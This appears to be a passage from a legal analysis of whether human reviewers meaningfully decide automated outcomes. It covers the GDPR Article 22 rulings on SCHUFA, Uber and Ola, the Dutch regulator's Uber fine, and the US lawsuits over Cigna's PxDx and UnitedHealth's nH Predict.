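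The gap is real, though the Court could perhaps have closed it another way. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party had already said that a lender relying on an agency's score must be able to explain the score and its rationale. Judges could have enforced that duty and left lenders to obtain the information from the agencies by contract. But this would have helped only applicants whose bank had itself made a solely automated decision. If a bank employee had played a meaningful part in the refusal, Article 22 would not have covered the score, however much it influenced the employee. The Court's solution therefore protects applicants better, even if it stretches the word "decision".

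Germany's federal judges now treat every calculation of a score as a decision, and they consider the bank's reliance on the score only when they ask whether the decision significantly affected the person. The meaning of "decision" therefore no longer depends on which bank receives the score, although SCHUFA still cannot tell in advance which scores will fall under Article 22.

The argument from a gap is weaker when one organisation both runs the software and employs the reviewer. An insurer in that position can explain both the recommendation and the refusal, so no information is lost between two companies. A claimant could still argue that the recommendation was itself the decision because the reviewer drew strongly on it. The Court's broad definition supports that argument, but *SCHUFA* involved separate companies and did not settle the point. The safer argument for such a claimant is the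 older one from the guidelines, that the reviewer had no actual influence on the result. It requires evidence about the reviewers, which Dutch judges examined when Uber and Ola drivers challenged decisions about their work.

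## What did European courts and regulators find when they looked at the reviewers?

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had closed three drivers' accounts through solely automated decisions, although Uber said its employees had investigated each case. A fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account. The court's reported reasons concern what Uber could show about its reviewers' work, not how fast they worked.

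### What Uber said about its reviewers in 2021

A group of UK drivers and one Portuguese driver brought three cases in Amsterdam against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. They wanted to see the data the companies held on them and learn how the companies' software affected their work.

The Amsterdam District Court decided the cases in March 2021. One of them concerned accounts that Uber had closed for alleged fraud. The Leiden law professor Zwenne (2022), in *Big data, artificiële intelligentie & AVG*, quotes the procedure that Uber described to the judges:

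1. Software flags possible fraud, and the app locks the driver out until the driver contacts an Uber employee.
2. Depending on how serious or prolonged the activity is, Uber warns the driver or a member of its risk team investigates.
3. The investigator follows internal protocols that list signs of fraud, and also considers other facts that seem relevant from experience.
4. Uber can close the account if two members of the team agree that there is a consistent pattern of fraud. If they disagree, a third member investigates.

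According to the law firm De Clercq, the judges accepted this explanation as evidence of meaningful involvement. But a written procedure can be thorough even if the staff almost always follow the software.

The rule that two people must agree works only if each of them is willing to disagree with the software. Suppose that each employee, including a third who settles any disagreement, independently accepts 95% of mistaken fraud flags. The first two both accept the flag in about 90% of cases. They split in another 9.5%, and the third then nearly always accepts it. More than 99% of mistaken flags therefore end in a closed account, compared with 95% if one employee decided alone. If each employee instead accepts only 20% of mistaken flags, the same rule roughly halves the errors, to about 10%.

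The judges accepted that no person decided on the temporary lockout in step 1. They still didn't count it as a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because it had no lasting effect on the driver.

The Ola case, which concerned suspensions and pay penalties, among other things, went better for the drivers. The court found that Ola had made a fully automated decision and ordered the company to explain the logic behind it. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), no Dutch court had previously recognised a right to such an explanation.

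On 14 April 2021 the district court published another Uber judgment, which seemed to contradict the one from March. It declared that Uber's decisions to close five other drivers' accounts were solely automated, and it annulled them. Butler (2021), in *Court tells Uber to reinstate five UK drivers sacked by automated process*, reported that the drivers had accused Uber of acting on mistaken information from its technology. Uber had one week to restore the accounts and had to pay €3,536.89 in costs, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The blog dates the order to 14 April, but Zwenne dates the judgment to 24 February, before the March rulings. The declaration doesn't describe what any employee did, so it is little help in telling a real review from a nominal one.

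### Why the appeal court was not convinced

The Court of Appeal ruled on all three March cases on 4 April 2023. In the case about closed accounts, Uber again relied on its risk team in Kraków. Uber's software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and two team members made the final decision, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Uber added that its protocols required staff to analyse facts beyond the software's output.

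The judges weren't satisfied that the team's investigations were much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by WageIndicator's *April 2023*. They found several gaps in Uber's evidence:

- Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions about these particular drivers.
- The judges saw no evidence that Uber had contacted three of the four drivers or otherwise let them give their point of view.
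- The judges had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a warning and a temporary lockout, and then used the conversation to decide whether to close the account.

Uber's best evidence would probably have been examples of drivers reinstated after speaking to the review team, because they would have shown that a review could change the outcome. If the team had cleared 200 of 1,000 flagged drivers this way, for example, it would be hard to call its work symbolic.

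The court held that Uber had closed the accounts of drivers 1, 2 and 4, as numbered in the judgment, based solely on automated processing and had infringed Article 22. Uber's messages to these three mentioned fraud but gave no details. Driver 3 had received a description of the behaviour in question, and nobody disputed Uber's statement that it had interviewed this driver before closing the account. The court considered that enough to make real human intervention plausible.

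WageIndicator's entry contradicts these results by concluding that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention, which also conflicts with its own account of the court's reasoning. The entry may have confused the appeal ruling with the district court's 2021 ruling, which did reach that conclusion. Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers, describes the appeal judgment as overturning the lower court's finding on human review.

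An interview is useful evidence because the driver knows whether it took place. It can also give the reviewer information the software didn't have, such as the reason for an odd route. But it is an imperfect test, since an employee could phone every driver and close the account regardless of what they say, while a colleague who studies the trip records for an hour without calling anyone may be willing to clear the driver. Under the European guidelines on Article 22, the reviewer must be able to change the decision and must consider the relevant data, and an interview alone doesn't establish either.

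### Who had to prove what

The drivers had to assert, and if necessary prove, that Uber's decisions were solely automated. But Uber had a heavier duty than usual to give reasons for denying this, because Uber held most of the relevant information. *Profilering en geautomatiseerde besluitvorming, andere rechten van betrokkenen, en transparantie* (Zwenne, 2024) quotes the judges on both points. Uber did not meet this duty to give reasons, so the three drivers won without having to prove what had happened in Kraków.

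This duty applies regardless of how soon a refusal followed a score, unlike the presumption that German courts now apply to credit scores. But a company can meet the duty with a detailed and convincing account of the review.

In March 2023 the Amsterdam District Court held, in a case against Facebook, that the GDPR requires an organisation to prove that its data processing is lawful. If the appeal court had applied that stricter rule to Uber, any remaining doubt about the reviewers would have counted against the company. Under the rule the court did apply, a company that explains its review properly can still win if the judges remain unsure.

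### What the finding meant for the drivers

The finding also determined who could demand an explanation, because the appeal court read Article 15 of the GDPR as giving only people subject to a solely automated decision a right to information about the software's logic. Uber had therefore wrongly refused the requests of drivers 1, 2 and 4, but driver 3's request failed. Uber also argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets about how it fights fraud, but the judges held that this couldn't justify withholding everything.

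Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, objects that the person affected also needs an explanation when software plays a crucial part in a decision that a person finally takes. The judges had relied on the English and French versions of Article 15, but Metikoš argues that both also allow a broader reading. Austria's data protection authority had taken the broader view in September 2020, when it granted a request for information even though the decision was not fully automated. The objection seems right for someone in driver 3's position, because the interview that gave this driver a chance to respond also removed the right to learn how the software had picked out the account.

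Uber now had to tell the successful drivers which factors it had considered and how much weight they had overall. On 5 October 2023 the district court found that it had not done so for two drivers, from the UK and Portugal. The penalty of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000, which corresponds to 146 days. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the union that supported the drivers, Uber had supplied more information only about the human review. Uber also argued again that the decisions were not automated, and the judge rejected this. The court penalised Uber for failing to disclose information and did not reassess the reviewers.

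### Decisions that happen before any review

In the Ola appeal, the judges did not have to assess a reviewer to find that a decision was automated. Ola calculated a fraud probability score for drivers and expressed it internally as "suspicious" or "not suspicious". According to Zwenne, the court treated the score itself as the decision, rather than any action Ola later took because of it. The score affected drivers significantly because Ola's next steps depended on it. A bad score also implied a serious accusation, which could lead to a report to the taxi regulator and the loss of a licence.

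The Court of Justice reasoned similarly about credit scores eight months later in *SCHUFA*, but there one company produced the score and another used it, while Ola did both. The Dutch judgment therefore supports the argument that a recommendation can be an automated decision even when the same company employs the person who acts on it, though it doesn't settle the point for the rest of the EU.

The judges took a similar view of Uber's average passenger ratings. Uber only averaged the ratings that passengers gave, but it said in its privacy statement that the average could be a ground for deactivation. The judges considered this indirect effect significant.

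### The Dutch regulator's fine

The Dutch data protection authority reached a similar result for automatic lockouts in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, sent to CNIL, the French regulator. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

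Uber disputes this and says it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026). The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the events took place between 2018 and 2022, and that Uber has since stopped the practices and has appealed. No court has yet given a final ruling.

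The district court dismissed temporary lockouts in 2021 because they didn't last, whereas the authority considered them significant because a locked-out driver can't take rides or earn money through Uber. The authority's view seems more realistic for people who live on what they earn from the app, although the length of the lockout should still matter. A driver loses very little if a phone call ends the lockout after ten minutes, but may be unable to pay the rent if it lasts two weeks.

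The French regulator's list doesn't include permanent deactivations for fraud, the decisions the Kraków team handled. The fine therefore doesn't establish whether that team's reviews were real for drivers who didn't sue.

A 2026 class action may extend the dispute to drivers' everyday work. In WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the writ, a Dutch foundation alleges that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention. The district court held in 2021 that ride allocation did not affect drivers significantly enough to fall under Article 22. The foundation will have to overcome that objection and prove that no person is involved.

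### Where speed could have come in

In the Uber appeal, the successful claims differed from the unsuccessful one in whether there had been contact with the driver. The judges also asked how the team had influenced decisions and whether a conversation could change the result. For Ola's scores and the automatic lockouts, the judges mainly considered whether anyone had taken part before the decision affected the driver and how serious the effect was. The reported reasons for these rulings do not include time per case.

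That isn't surprising. If nobody reviewed a lockout, there was no review time to measure. In the case about closed accounts, Uber's evidence was so general that the judges could reject it without asking how long an investigation took. The drivers would also have had difficulty raising the issue of review time, since Uber held most of the information about its risk team.

A speed figure could still be useful under the Dutch rule on evidence. Suppose a company's own reports show that 40 investigators each work 150 hours a month and together handle 36,000 fraud flags in that time. If two people must look at every flag, the team does 72,000 reviews in 6,000 hours, or at most five minutes each. That may be enough time to spot that a driver has claimed the same trip twice, but it is probably too short to compare several weeks of trips and phone the driver. The drivers would still bear the burden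 of proof, but the company would have a specific allegation to answer, and describing its protocols would be a poor answer if it could have produced the team's logs.

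## Can an average of 1.2 seconds a claim show that no doctor decided?

An average of 1.2 seconds a claim is strong evidence that doctors at the insurer Cigna did not read patients' medical records before refusing their claims. It is weaker evidence that the doctors decided nothing, because Cigna says these claims needed only a check of billing codes against its coverage policy. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit over the refusals go ahead, relying more on what Cigna's health plans had promised than on the doctors' speed. No court has yet tested whether the figure is right.

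### How PxDx works

Cigna covers or administers health plans for about 18 million people. It checks some of their claims through a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The news organisation ProPublica described the process in March 2023 in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, which it reported with The Capitol Forum. Its account and Cigna's agree on most of the steps:

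1. A patient has a test or treatment, and the doctor's office sends Cigna a bill with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis.
2. Software checks whether the diagnosis is one that Cigna accepts for that procedure.
3. If it is, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.
5. The medical director signs off on the refusal. Former employees say that doctors did this in batches, without seeing any patient records.
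6. Cigna sends the patient a letter. The patient can appeal, or the treating doctor can submit the bill again with a different diagnosis code.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, got one of these letters after a blood test for vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill because the test was not "medically necessary", although it had confirmed the deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, writing that van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. A slower first review might not have helped van Terheyden, since the second doctor referred to his records and still upheld the refusal.

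PxDx made it worthwhile to refuse small claims. A refusal normally involved a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. Its officials expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal, which is less than an ordinary review could have cost.

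### Do ProPublica's figures fit together?

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused about 60,000 in one month. The counts for individual doctors come from an internal spreadsheet with a column headed "PxDx", and former Cigna doctors said the numbers in it were total denials. The article also attributes the average to company documents, but it doesn't explain how the time was measured.

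At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals took all the doctors together 100 hours over two months. That leaves little time for careful reviews. Spending two minutes on just 1% of the claims would have used up all 100 hours.

The claim counts provide a separate check on the average. A doctor who did nothing but PxDx reviews for 160 working hours could have spent at most 9.6 seconds on each of 60,000 claims. The spreadsheet lists two other doctors with more than 80,000 and more than 63,000 refusals over two months. At the same monthly hours, they could have spent at most about 14 and 18 seconds per claim. These limits are consistent with the 1.2-second average but can't confirm it.

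A former Cigna doctor gave a third figure, saying that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". That is 0.2 seconds per claim, a sixth of the 1.2-second average. Both figures could be right. A batch of 50 takes a minute at the average speed, so the doctor may have been describing only the clicking, not the time it took to open the list or glance through it. Other doctors may also have worked more slowly.

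At an ordinary reading speed of 238 words a minute, a doctor can read about five words in 1.2 seconds and 38 in 9.6 seconds. Neither is enough to read a medical record, so the counts alone show that the busiest doctor can't have read most of the records, even if the 1.2-second average is wrong. But 9.6 seconds is enough to compare two codes with a memorized rule. That would be very difficult in 1.2 seconds and impossible in 0.2 seconds. The disputed average therefore matters most if Cigna can persuade a court that its doctors only had to check the codes.

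Cost doesn't fully explain the speed either. Spending one minute on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 5,000 hours, or about 16 doctors working full-time for two months. If a doctor's time cost $200 an hour (an invented figure), that minute would have cost $3.33 per refusal.

### Cigna's answer

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete". The company also said it was "incorrect" that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. In a longer reply published later, Cigna Healthcare, the company's insurance business, said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said Cigna checks these claims after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of PxDx, and patients who used a doctor in Cigna's network should not receive a bill if Cigna refuses to pay.

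All this lowers the stakes for patients, but it has no bearing on who made the decision. The same is true of Cigna's statement that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, since nobody objects to a machine paying a claim. The number of mismatched claims that the doctors decided to pay would be more useful, but neither Cigna's reply nor ProPublica's article gives it.

Cigna also denies that PxDx is an algorithm. Three days after the California lawsuit began, Cigna Healthcare (2023) described it in a press release as software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and Cigna (2025) repeated in court that it was not an algorithm. In ordinary computing terms, a fixed procedure for comparing codes with a list is an algorithm, though a very simple one. The label shouldn't matter much to whether a doctor made the decision. But the simplicity does help Cigna, because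 a doctor needs less time to check a simple comparison than a complicated prediction.

Cigna makes its best argument in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarised the California case. Cigna says there that its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and that they could rely on coverage policies based on published research. On this view, most of the medical judgment went into writing the policy, and applying it to one claim is quick. For example, Cigna accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes for vitamin D tests. A doctor who has seen thousands of these claims may recognise at once a code that isn't on the list, even though nobody can read 200 codes in a second.

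That could be a real check if the doctors looked at each claim and sometimes disagreed with the software. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors didn't. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the development of PxDx, said it "is not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". Cigna can't easily dismiss him as a witness, because its lawyers cite his explanation that PxDx identified claims Cigna had a right to deny.

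Cigna also says it largely modelled PxDx on the process used by the federal agency that runs Medicare. According to ProPublica, though, Medicare's automatic system blocks wrongly coded claims and doesn't refuse payment on medical grounds. Cigna told van Terheyden that his test was medically unnecessary, and many states require a doctor's review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds. If Cigna had returned the bill because the codes didn't match, it might have had a better case for leaving the work to software.

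Regulators' first reactions depended on whether the reporting was right and were not findings against Cigna. The Maryland Insurance Administration saw "some red flags" and wrote that if doctors were truly rubber-stamping the software's output, they would find it difficult to comply with state law. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, thought the speed warranted at least an investigation.

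### What the judge decided in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

A lawsuit against Cigna over PxDx began in California in July 2023. By June 2024, six patients were suing and seeking to represent everyone whose claims Cigna had refused through PxDx. Their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) cites ProPublica's article for the 1.2-second figure, so it does not independently confirm that figure.

The patients made three legal claims. Two were under ERISA, the federal law that governs health and pension plans provided by private employers. In the first, the patients asked for the benefits Cigna had refused to pay. In the second, they accused Cigna of breaching its fiduciary duty to run their plans according to the plan terms and in the members' interest. The third claim was under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over business practices that break other laws.

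Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed on 31 March. The results differed from one patient to another:

| Patients | Unpaid benefits | Breach of fiduciary duty | California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kisting-Leung, Thornhill, Bredlow | Dismissed: no plan terms cited | Dismissed: no standing | Dismissed: no standing |
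| Rentsch | Dismissed: too late, and no plan terms cited | Allowed | Dismissed: too late |
| Dababneh, Abbas | Dismissed: no plan terms cited | Allowed | Allowed |

To have standing to sue in federal court, a person must have suffered harm traceable to the conduct in dispute. Cigna submitted a sworn statement from one of its medical officers, Julie Kessel, that every PxDx refusal produces a particular letter and that no such letters existed for Kisting-Leung, Thornhill or Bredlow. Cigna's records listed other reasons for these refusals. In its request to dismiss the case, Cigna (2024) said that Kisting-Leung's plan didn't cover her ultrasounds and that Thornhill's medical records had never arrived.

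The judge could consider evidence on this question, unlike on most of Cigna's other objections, but the three patients offered none. They lost both legal claims that depended on PxDx. The average of 1.2 seconds couldn't help them because it described a process their insurance claims hadn't gone through.

The claim for unpaid benefits failed for all six patients because they didn't identify any plan terms that entitled them to payment. Kisting-Leung quoted Cigna's coverage policy on ultrasounds, but the judge treated that as an internal guideline, not as part of her plan. Review speed was irrelevant here because an insurer owes nothing for a test the plan doesn't cover, however carelessly its doctor refused payment.

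The judge mentioned another remedy in a footnote. A patient can ask a court to order the insurer to process the claim again if the insurer applied the wrong standard and the patient might be entitled to benefits under the right one. These patients hadn't asked for that, though it seems a natural request for someone who says no doctor considered the claim.

In their claim for breach of fiduciary duty, the patients did cite a plan term, alleging that Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna replied that doctors had made the decisions, since the complaint itself described them using PxDx to deny claims in batches.

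Courts sometimes defer to an insurer's interpretation of its own plan, and the judge assumed, without deciding, that Cigna deserved this deference. The judge still rejected Cigna's interpretation, holding that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language.

If the patients win this claim, the court could order Cigna to change how it handles insurance claims. They also want Cigna to give up money it gained through PxDx, but the judge didn't need to decide whether they could have that.

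The patients relied on section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code, which is older than SB 1120, the state's law on software in coverage decisions. Under that section, no individual other than a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had complied because the patients didn't allege that anyone except a doctor or licensed professional had reviewed their claims.

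The judge read the rule about which "individual" may refuse a claim as requiring a licensed professional to make the decision. The rule doesn't mention software, but this reading is more sensible than one that leaves software free to refuse claims, which would let an insurer avoid the rule by removing every human from the process. Assuming the patients' allegations were true, PxDx, rather than the doctors, was denying the claims. The judge added that a doctor allegedly "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm" when the average review lasts 1.2 seconds.

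### Why ERISA did not block the California claim

Cigna also argued that ERISA barred the patients from using California law. ERISA overrides state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans, and the judge agreed that a complaint about how an insurer processes benefit claims normally falls into that category. But ERISA's *savings clause* exempts state laws that regulate insurance.

A state law qualifies for this exception if it is aimed specifically at insurers and substantially affects how insurer and customer share risk. Section 1367.01(e) met the first condition because it restricts how health plans decide medical necessity. It met the second because it stops insurers from offering Californians a lower premium in exchange for letting software, or an unqualified employee, decide what is medically necessary. The judge also thought insurers would probably pay more claims if a licensed professional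 had to review them.

ERISA therefore did not expressly override the California claim. The ruling could help patients elsewhere who get insurance through an employer and want to rely on a similar state law, though other courts don't have to follow a single trial judge's decision. ERISA can also displace a state-law claim that duplicates or adds to its own remedies. Cigna didn't argue that this claim did so, and the judge left the question open.

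### What the speed figure added

The patients probably didn't need the 1.2-second average to support their fiduciary claim. In analyzing that claim, the judge didn't mention the figure and relied on two other allegations, that the plan promised a decision by a medical director and that PxDx made the decision instead. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) likewise attributed the result to Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care.

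Suppose the plan had promised only that Cigna would check claims "under its usual procedures". The doctors could have been just as fast, but the patients would have had no broken promise to cite. Suppose instead that the plan promised a medical director's decision and the doctors took 30 seconds to approve each batch of refusals without looking at the individual claims. The argument about pushing a button would be just as strong.

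An insurer can accept that software proposed a refusal and still argue that a doctor supervised it. On the California claim, the judge used the 1.2-second average to reject that possibility, but relied first on the allegation that the algorithm was denying the claims. The judge didn't say how many seconds would have been enough, or whether a doctor may approve a batch after checking the rule behind it.

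The 1.2-second figure is still in dispute. Cigna says in the joint scheduling report that discovery will show it to be inaccurate, and that it wouldn't support the patients' claims even if it were true. Cigna didn't offer its own figure.

### The evidence since the ruling

The judge allowed the patients to rewrite their complaint, but they chose to continue with the claims that had survived. The *Joint Stipulation* (2025) still listed Dababneh, Rentsch and Abbas as plaintiffs that August. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August 2026, lists only Dababneh and Rentsch. If Abbas has left the case, Dababneh is the only remaining plaintiff with a surviving claim under California law.

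By that date Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the patients' lawyers had begun to question its witnesses under oath. The two sides asked the judge to set 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the patients' class certification brief and first expert reports, which could include an estimate of how long a proper PxDx review takes. Cigna would respond by 11 January 2027 and the patients would reply by 15 March, so a ruling on the class is unlikely before the spring of 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

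A second proposed class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023) dates the case to 2 November 2023 and notes that by March 2024 Cigna had asked the court to dismiss it. The lawyers in both cases use the same document searches, and each Cigna witness testifies only once for both. Both sets of plaintiffs will therefore probably receive any records of how long the doctors spent on claims.

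In California, the patients will argue that everyone in the class shares the question of whether a doctor or PxDx refused their claims. Cigna will rely on differences it has already listed: the reasons for refusal varied with the test and its coverage policy, only some members appealed, and many used doctors in Cigna's network and should never have received a bill. The 1.2-second average helps the patients with their shared question, but it can't show which of them lost money.

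If the records show that doctors regularly took claims out of a batch and paid them, Cigna could argue that the doctors were really reviewing claims despite the speed. If they instead show that doctors approved nearly every refusal, including refusals of claims that Cigna later paid on appeal, Cigna would find it hard to maintain that the doctors were deciding anything.

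## What if reviewers take their time but are expected to follow the prediction?

A review can take an hour and still be nominal if the reviewer isn't free to disagree with the software. Patients suing UnitedHealth, one of the largest US health insurers, allege that employees faced discipline for departing from the predictions of a tool called nH Predict. UnitedHealth replies that doctors decide every refusal and don't rely on the tool. A federal court in Minnesota has let two of the patients' claims continue and ordered the company to hand over documents about how it managed its reviewers, but it hasn't yet decided who is right.

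### What nH Predict does

Many older patients are too weak to go home when they leave hospital, so they move to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy. The nH Predict tool estimates how long they will need to stay. According to the patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), it compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million, and produces a target discharge date.

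A company called naviHealth developed the tool. It began managing this kind of care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought it the following year for $2.5 billion. The process has four steps, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026):

1. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the prediction to plan the patient's discharge and to help choose a date for checking whether the patient still needs the facility.
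2. For that check, the coordinator collects the facility's records. The coordinator can approve more days but can't refuse them.
3. If the coordinator can't establish that the stay is still medically necessary, the case goes to a medical director.
4. The medical director reviews the patient's clinical information and approves or refuses further coverage.

About 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors work for naviHealth. UnitedHealth says the medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It says the tool mainly helps staff and families prepare for discharge, for example by arranging home care in time.

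The lawsuit is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and that his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes that the algorithm determined when his coverage ended. UnitedHealth denies using the algorithm this way.

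### Pressure instead of speed

The lawsuit over Cigna's PxDx process relies partly on how few seconds its doctors spent on each claim. The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict saves the company from paying doctors to review each case individually, but they don't say how long such a review takes. They mainly argue that employees weren't free to disagree with the prediction, so it makes little difference how long they looked at a file.

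They allege that UnitedHealth set targets to keep stays in skilled nursing facilities within 1% of the days the tool had projected. They also allege that employees who departed from the projections were disciplined and dismissed, whether or not the patient needed more care. Both allegations come from reporting by the news site STAT. Potter dates the target to 2023 and attributes it to naviHealth's internal documents. UnitedHealth Group denied both allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September.

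The freedom such a target would leave depends on whether it applied to each stay or to an average. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours, so a coordinator who had to meet the target for every patient could not approve a single extra day. If the target was an average, a coordinator with 50 such patients would have 850 predicted days and could exceed them by 8.5. One patient who needed nine more days would exceed that allowance unless someone else left early. An average target leaves some room for judgment, but it still gives the coordinator a reason to avoid each extension.

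Employees could meet the target without giving in to pressure, because if the predictions were accurate on average, even employees who ignored them would end up close to the total. The alleged discipline matters more, because it would show what happened to an employee who thought the prediction was wrong for a particular patient.

The patients also have to connect the pressure to the doctors. In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), their lawyers say naviHealth evaluates coordinators directly on how closely they follow the tool's output. But coordinators can't refuse coverage, so UnitedHealth can accept that coordinators felt pressure and still maintain that an independent doctor made each refusal.

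A prediction could still affect a doctor who never sees it. Suppose two patients are recovering equally slowly, but the tool predicts 14 days for one and 21 for the other. The coordinator may send the first patient's case to a medical director a week earlier. The patient loses nothing if the doctor reads the records and approves more care, but if the doctor usually accepts that a referred case should end, the prediction has in effect determined when care stops.

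One check is to compare the date of each refusal with the date the tool predicted. Most of the patients named in the lawsuit lost coverage after roughly 8 to 19 days. But even a close match would be ambiguous. UnitedHealth says coordinators use the tool to help schedule reviews, so refusals would fall near the predicted date even if every doctor judged independently. The most informative cases are patients whose medical records contradicted the prediction, like the loan applicants whose strong incomes conflicted with their credit scores. If doctors regularly extended those patients' coverage past the predicted date, that would be strong evidence against the patients' theory.

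### What successful appeals can show

The most widely repeated number in the case is a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. The patients base it on an allegation that more than 90% of refusals are reversed, either in an insurer's internal appeal or by a federal administrative law judge. This must be a share of the refusals that patients appealed, since the patients also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. They don't say how many refusals were appealed or reversed, and they make the allegation "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but don't claim to know it first-hand.

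Even if these two percentages are accurate, they are almost no guide to how many refusals are wrong overall. Out of 100,000 refusals, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. If the appeal decisions were all correct, the total number of wrong refusals could be anything from 180 to 99,980, depending on how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong.

The 0.2% is also doubtful because it comes from a study of insurance sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not of Medicare Advantage. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals, so about 307,000 refusals, or just under 10% of the total, were reversed. This is worrying even without assuming that the 88% of refusals that patients didn't appeal were wrong as often.

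The appealed cases are not a random sample. Patients are more likely to appeal if their doctor thinks the refusal was clearly wrong, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate among all refusals. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, especially if no relative can help, so some of the worst refusals may never be appealed. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

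A reversal doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake, because the patient may have sent new records. The share of refusals reversed is also not an error rate for the tool, because the tool also makes predictions for patients whose care UnitedHealth pays for in full. UnitedHealth adds that the 90% figure appears to relate to Medicare Advantage plans across the market, including other insurers' plans.

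Even a reliable reversal rate wouldn't show who made the original decision, because a doctor can read a whole file and still apply too strict a standard. Comparing UnitedHealth's refusals with one another would help more. Suppose patients won 90% of appeals when coverage ended on the predicted day, but only 40% when it ended on another day (both figures are invented). If the two groups of patients were otherwise similar, that gap would suggest that doctors were deferring to the prediction when they should have disagreed with it.

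### Why two legal claims survived

Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the lawsuit on 13 February 2025. The patients had also sued for unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith, according to Georgetown Law's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. But the federal Medicare Act overrides many state-law claims about Medicare Advantage plans. According to UnitedHealth's summary of the ruling, the dismissed claims would have required the court to decide matters that federal law governs, such as whether a patient was entitled to more care or whether a clinical judgment was reasonable.

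The breach of contract claim survived because the judge could decide it by comparing UnitedHealth's conduct with its own documents, without deciding how many days of therapy anyone needed. The company's *evidence of coverage*, which sets out a member's benefits, stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions on claims. A related claim for breach of the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty that the law reads into contracts, also survived.

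The Cigna patients relied on a similar promise, but two of them also had a claim under California law. The Minnesota patients have only the contract claims left, so they depend more on what UnitedHealth wrote. In June 2025 Judge Tunheim refused UnitedHealth's request to reconsider, but confirmed that the contract claims covered only breaches of the evidence of coverage.

The wording of the promise may cause problems for both sides. A nurse who works as a care coordinator is arguably "clinical services staff", which could help UnitedHealth if coordinators made some of the decisions. But the promise would mean very little if staff had to give the tool's answer.

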